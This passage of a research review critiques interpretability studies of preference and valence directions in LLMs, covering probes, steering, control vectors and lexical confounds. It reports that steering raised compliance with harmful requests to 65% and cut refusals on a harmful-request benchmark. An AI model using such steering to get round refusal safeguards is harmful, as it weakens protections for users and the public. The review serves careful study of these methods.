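|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Task content alone cannot produce the reversal in the first row, because the requests and replies are the same in both columns. Nor can a general effect of the persona prompt. Suppose the score were the sum of one term for the task and one for the persona:

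score = f(task) + g(persona)

Subtracting the benign score from the harmful one cancels the second term, so the difference would be the same under every persona. A reversal requires the persona to change how the tasks compare.

However, the encoder also received the persona prompt as input. Its difference shrank by about two-thirds under the evil persona, and in another test an instruction to lie reversed its scores for true and false statements. A stronger encoder might also reverse the scores for harmful tasks, since Kross's preferences can be inferred from the prompt. The experiment therefore rules out an explanation based on the task alone, but not one based on the whole conversation.

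The reversal is also less general than the headline result suggests, because it appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the difference moved towards zero without crossing it. A persona called Aura, who claims to have subjective experience, also reduced the difference without reversing it, so some of the change may come from adding any persona.

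The probe may instead detect whether a reply suits the character. A harmful reply would suit Kross but not the assistant. Many of the lie detectors discussed earlier failed in a similar way, by giving high scores to answers that followed the prompt.

Smaller changes to the prompt also moved the probe's scores. When the team added instructions such as "you adore cheese", changes in the relevant tasks' scores correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. In a harder version, one sentence of a ten-sentence biography expressed either love or dislike of a subject. Switching from dislike to love raised the matching task's score more than any of the other 49 tasks' scores in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues argue that a probe for descriptive features would miss such a small edit. But the edited sentence names the subject and states the attitude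 to it, so a text encoder could plausibly pass this test too.

### Steering worked in Gemma but not in Qwen

To test whether the model uses this direction, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's weight vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the first of these tasks rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99 as the strength increased from −6% to +6% of the typical activation length. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The team chose the 6% limit after seeing results from the same 150 task pairs, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but the effect is far too large for that choice to explain it.

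Steering also helps answer the objection about character. The evil persona chose a benign task over a harmful one when the team added the vector to the benign task. If the vector only strengthened obedience to the persona prompt, the persona should have chosen the harmful task whichever task the team added the vector to.

The vector may still represent willingness to do a task rather than a preference between tasks. Adding it at every token raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some benign requests. Harmful requests rank lowest for the default assistant, so a probe for utility could easily learn to detect requests the model refuses. Two results count against the vector being a simple refusal direction. Steering also controlled choices between two benign tasks, and strong positive steering sometimes made the model turn down work as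 beneath it. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might make a task more salient. Steering with a vector for emphasis or importance would test this directly.

At the layers where the team steered, the probe was more accurate in Qwen (correlation 0.946) than in Gemma (0.874). Yet going from full negative to full positive steering changed the choice probability by 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs, but steering much more strongly did not increase the effect. A probe can therefore predict preferences very accurately from a direction even if steering along it has little effect on choices.

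### Party probes and weaker baselines

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) use "preference" differently, to mean how people with given characteristics vote. They trained probes on seven models to recognise which party a political position belongs to, using material from voting-advice websites in six countries. The probes' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99, compared with about 0.33 for probes trained on shuffled labels and about 0.24 for probes with random weights.

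Neither baseline tests how well a classifier could do from the words alone. The training texts include the parties' explanations of their positions, which probably contain characteristic phrases, so a classifier using word counts might also score well. Ball and colleagues report that two regression baselines reached about 0.93, but these used the same activations, so they show how training methods compare, not how activations compare with text.

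The team next looked for neurons whose output weights aligned with a party's probe. They kept a neuron only if reversing its contribution lowered the probability of the party's name. They then amplified the selected neurons while the model answered non-political questions, such as which ice cream a person would order. This raised the score of the party's name, while random vectors of equal size had no significant effect.

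The neurons had been filtered to keep those that promote a party's name, but the random vectors had not passed the same filter. Amplifying neurons chosen this way would probably promote the name again, whether or not the probe had found anything political. In preliminary experiments without the filter, the effects were inconsistent. A fairer control would take neurons at random, apply the filter and amplify those that pass.

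Ball and colleagues do have evidence from outside the model: forecasts based on the selected neurons were often closer to election surveys than forecasts based on the model's answers, though this varied by country and voter characteristic. This supports the claim that the activations contain useful information about voters. They explicitly do not claim that the models have political preferences of their own.

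### Valence hidden from the text

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a valence vector from short first-person passages. Four kinds described positive states, such as relief and contentment, and four described negative ones, such as dread and frustration. They subtracted the mean activation for negative passages from the mean for positive ones, then removed the ten main directions of variation among neutral passages so that the vector would not reflect ordinary differences between texts.

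In the main experiment, a model writes six short descriptions of each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0, without any steering. The researchers then run the finished conversation through the model again and add the valence vector only during the turns about one zone. They switch it off before asking where the model would like to continue. The visible text is identical with and without steering. Only the key-value cache differs, which is the model's stored record of earlier tokens that its attention heads consult later. The outcome is

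effect = [log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)] with steering − the same difference without steering

In one session with OLMo-2-32B, full positive steering raised the difference in log probability from 1.78 without steering to 3.53, an effect of 1.75. The odds of choosing the steered zone rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1.

A text-only baseline cannot explain this effect, because the text stays the same. The experiment therefore goes further than the one with the evil persona, which required changing the prompt. The effect may still not be specific to valence, because any change to the cache might affect the choice.

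### Indoor, large and fast as control directions

Berg and Kaiser therefore used the same general procedure to build vectors for indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow. These arbitrary contrasts, applied to steering, serve a similar purpose to the non-moral concepts in the study of moral foundations. All three vectors were almost at right angles to the valence vector, with cosines of at most 0.07, and the researchers added them at the same length.

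The valence vector had a larger effect than these controls in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B, where the valence effect was not robust.

Some of the control directions moved the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them. Berg and Kaiser interpret this as a general preference against steering. It helps to split the effects at full positive and full negative strength, E₊ and E₋, into two parts:

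signed part = (E₊ − E₋) / 2, unsigned part = (E₊ + E₋) / 2

If adding a vector changes the log odds by −1.2 and subtracting it changes them by −0.8, the signed part is −0.2 and the unsigned part is −1.0. Most of the effect would come from disturbing the model rather than from the concept. Valence produced the clearest signed response.

A control vector can only be informative if it works. The researchers checked this by steering while the model answered questions such as whether its surroundings were indoor or outdoor. These are the changes in log odds in favour of the first word when they steered towards the first word and then towards the second:

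| Model | Indoor / outdoor | Large / small | Fast / slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | +0.68 / −0.37 | +4.09 / −1.81 | +2.34 / −2.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +1.02 / −0.91 | +1.71 / −5.53 | +6.28 / −5.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.88 / −0.51 | +3.89 / −8.95 | +5.55 / +3.56 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −1.80 / −4.12 | +1.24 / −2.43 | +1.40 / −0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.47 / −5.68 | −0.57 / −8.80 | +5.16 / −4.09 |

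The first number in each cell should be positive and the second negative, and 27 of the 30 changes have the expected sign. But the vectors differ greatly in strength despite having the same length. In OLMo, the indoor/outdoor vector changed the answer to its own question by less than one unit, so its small effect on the choice of zone is weak evidence that valence is special. The large/small vector is a better control for that model.

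The choice of dose also favours valence. For each model, Berg and Kaiser looked for the strongest dose at which the valence vector visibly changed the text's tone and the text stayed coherent. They then used the same dose for the controls. Setting each vector's dose by its effect on its own concept would be fairer.

Size and speed also have little to do with whether a place is worth returning to. Vectors for safe/dangerous, familiar/strange or beautiful/ugly would test the valence interpretation more directly. If the safety vector had as large an effect as the valence vector, the result would still show that hidden states influence choices, but there would be less reason to attribute the effect to valence.

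### Why random vectors are easy to beat

Most steering studies use random vectors of equal length as their control. A random vector is spread thinly over all the dimensions of the residual stream, and the model may use only some of them for a given choice. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 dimensions. Suppose that 50 directions affect the choice. On average, a random vector has 50/5,376, or 0.9%, of its squared length in those directions, which is about 10% of its length. If a vector built from natural texts had half of its squared length there, or 71% of its length, it would have about seven times as much influence as the random vector, even if the texts were about something unrelated to the choice, such as kitchens and gardens.

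A somewhat stronger control would be the difference between the average activations of two random groups of ordinary passages, scaled to the same length. Unlike a random vector, it would point in a direction that natural text produces. A vector for an unrelated concept is stronger still because it also has a consistent meaning.

Averaging the effects of many random vectors weakens the control. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so if effects are roughly proportional to strength, the average will be close to zero however large the individual effects are. The spread of the effects is more informative. Berg and Kaiser found that valence had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models, on a measure that combined two versions of the question. The Monte Carlo formula gives a p-value of 1/25, or 0.04, for each model.

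Random directions can also have effects of their own. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector, which supposedly encodes preference, from Gemma's activations at every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing random directions instead disrupted more choices, with only 75% to 96% staying the same.

This is consistent with the finding that steering along a random direction had no effect. A steering test measures the average shift in choices towards the steered task, which stays the same if a disturbance flips equally many choices towards it and away from it, whereas the removal test counts every changed choice. Removing a random direction may disrupt choices because the direction overlaps slightly with the massive activations described earlier, so removing it spreads part of a very large value across other coordinates.

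The removal result also limits the claim about preferences, because Gemma can evidently choose without this vector. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation is spread over many directions. They claim only that they found a direction that predicts and steers choices, not that it is unique. When they repeatedly removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe, accuracy on familiar topics barely fell, but accuracy on left-out topics collapsed after the first removal. The original direction therefore seems to generalise best.

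Comparing against random vectors can make a result look significant when comparing against no steering does not. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo a tool that applied a steering vector the model had previously experienced. The model used the tool at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations after positive steering and 6.5% after random steering (p = 0.03). After no steering, the rate was 10%, which was not significantly different from the rate after positive steering (p = 0.35). Random steering may have reduced tool use in general, so Berg and Kaiser rightly conclude that the model does not clearly seek positive steering.

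### Nonsense words and axes for other concepts

In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used another kind of control. They wrote nine short stories, each about one emotion or a neutral scene, and generated 50 paraphrases of each. They averaged the activations for each story and took the main direction of variation among the nine averages as a valence axis. In Qwen3-4B, this axis separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUC of 0.832, without any training on reviews.

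In the control, the team replaced every content word in the stories with an invented word that followed English spelling, but kept the grammar and function words. The AUC fell from above 0.83 to about 0.52, close to the 0.51 for random directions, so the stories' sentence patterns do not explain the result.

The nonsense words removed both the stories' meaning and their emotional vocabulary, so an axis that only tracked words such as "heat", "sour" and "friend" would also have stopped working. To separate the two, a researcher could keep the emotional words and change the events, for example by having a character narrowly escape a disaster or receive a prize for cruelty.

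The same study includes a harder test for the valence axis. Radwan and colleagues applied their method to 20 further concepts, including urgency, sarcasm and complexity. On average, each axis separated the two poles of its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 and the poles of the other concepts with an AUC of 0.83. The team takes the gap of 0.13 as evidence that the axes are specific to their concepts.

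The axes are partly specific to their concepts, but 0.83 is a high baseline. Some of it comes from the scoring, which uses whichever orientation of an axis works better, so no score can fall below 0.5. Even so, an axis built for one concept usually carries a lot of information about others. The valence axis scored almost the same on film reviews, but the two figures come from different texts and are not directly comparable. The next step is to test the urgency and complexity axes on the reviews, and testing random directions would not substitute for that comparison.

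The valence axis also holds little information that is not available elsewhere in Qwen's activations. A new probe trained on all of the activations had an AUC of 0.909 for the reviews. When the team removed the valence axis and retrained the probe, the AUC was 0.907. The drop was only 0.002, but it was consistent, at 9.8 standard deviations larger than the drop from removing random directions.

### Do particular words explain the effects?

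Valence steering might work by making certain words more likely, which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) call "lexical mediation" in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They built vectors for 27 emotions and used them to find one axis for valence and another for arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Steering along the valence axis changed the tone of the text as expected. Steering along either axis also changed how often models refused requests, while nine random directions had almost no effect.

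Their explanation is that refusals depend on a few words. In Llama 3.1-8B, 83.4% of refusals began with "I", usually as part of "I can't", compared with 4.6% of compliant answers, which more often began with "Here" or "Yes". If the steering vector lowers the output score of "I" and raises those of "Here" and "Yes", the model may refuse less without any change in how it judges the request.

Most of the evidence concerns arousal. Setting the strength to +0.30 on the arousal axis lowered the refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%, and the total probability of refusal words as the first word from 89.6% to 65.4%. Valence had less consistent effects on refusal, even though the output weights of the two groups of words differ more along the valence axis (about 0.023) than along the arousal axis (about 0.007). If these weights were the whole explanation, valence should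 have had the larger effect.

The team also tested the explanation by freezing the scores of 21 typical words at their values for the first word of the answer. These are the refusal rates:

| | Scores free | Scores frozen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% | 26.0% |
| Arousal lowered | 90.0% | 44.0% |

Freezing 21 random words changed nothing, so refusals clearly depend on the selected words. Steering raised refusals by 3.5 points with the scores free and by 18 points with them frozen, which does not support Sun and colleagues' further claim that the steering effect collapses when the words are frozen. The experiment does not settle how steering works, because the frozen scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word, and refusals had little room to rise above 86.5%.

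Lexical mediation is a serious alternative explanation whenever the outcome is a word with an emotional tone. It applies less well to the choice of zones, because names like Zone W6 are emotionally neutral, the researchers assign them at random, and steering is off when the model answers. The valence vector cannot favour a zone just because its name sounds pleasant, so the model must have stored something about the zone during the earlier turns.

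### Changing how the answer is coded

Steering can also push the model towards a particular label, position or kind of answer. Suppose that it changes the log odds of naming the steered zone by g for any question, and by a further v because the model evaluates the zone differently. The effect on "which zone would you continue in?" is g + v. If the question is "which zone would you avoid?", a better evaluation makes the model less likely to name the zone, and the effect is g − v. Half the difference between the two effects recovers v:

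[(g + v) − (g − v)] / 2 = v

If both questions gave an effect of +2, v would be zero, and steering would only have made the model name the steered zone more often. A researcher who asked only where the model would continue would have reported a strong preference.

Berg and Kaiser asked both questions. In every model that showed an effect for "continue", the effect reversed for "avoid", as expected, and it became much stronger in OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the combined effect came entirely from "avoid". This might be because a general bias against naming the steered zone cancelled a real preference in the first question, or because the model responds to something peculiar to the second, and the combined score cannot distinguish these explanations.

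The same arithmetic applies when the options are called A and B and the researcher swaps them. Gilg and colleagues ran every steering pair in both orders, and another of their experiments shows why this matters. They copied activations from the end of one prompt into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order, which reversed the model's choice about 84% of the time. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the copied activations still reversed 31% of choices. So part of what the model stores before answering is which position to pick, regardless of the task there. If the steered task always came first, a push towards the first position would look like a preference for the task.

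### Comparing models of different sizes

Measurement choices can also create apparent differences between models. Sun and colleagues needed about seven times as much steering strength in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as in Llama 3.1-8B to change behaviour by a similar amount. Researchers who used Llama's range of steering strengths for all three models would have found a large effect in the smallest and very little in the largest, and might have concluded that valence and arousal matter less as models grow.

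Choosing a separate strength for each model avoids this problem but makes the slopes hard to compare. In the experiment with zones, a full dose was 15% of the typical activation length in Gemma and 70% in Mistral, so a steeper response per dose in Mistral could be due to the stronger intervention alone.

The contrast between Gemma and Qwen in the preference study needs the same caution. Gilg and colleagues mention that larger models might keep the preferences of different personas more separate. But these two models cannot establish a trend with size, because they also differ in architecture (Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model) and the team tested steering on 150 pairs in one and ten in the other.

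### Preferences without feelings

A functional preference is an internal state that makes a system consistently choose some options over others. The steering results in Gemma and the zone experiment are good evidence for such states. Neither result requires the model to feel anything, and both teams say their results do not show that it does. Gilg and colleagues note that some theories treat representations of good and bad as necessary but not sufficient for pleasant or unpleasant experience.

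One experiment by Berg and Kaiser makes it less natural to interpret the valence as a feeling. They rewrote the conversations so that a person called Maya, rather than the model, visited the zones. Steering during her visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering during its own visits had, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models. It also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. The model seems to store the valence as a fact about the place, which it uses whoever is choosing, rather than as a memory of how being there felt.

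The result with tools is closer to what researchers look for in animals. Under full negative steering, OLMo used a tool to remove the steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4% to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. In one conversation, it removed the steering in the same reply in which it denied having any experiences. However, the experiment did not prevent the steering from showing in the text, so gloomy or troubled wording in the model's earlier replies could have made a reset seem appropriate. Vectors for confusion or malfunction might have had the same effect as negative valence.

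Berg and Kaiser also compared OLMo at four stages of training. The valence vector hardly changed, with a cosine of 0.995 between the base model's vector and the final model's. But valence had little influence on the base model's choices. Most of the influence appeared during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains the model to favour the better of two answers.
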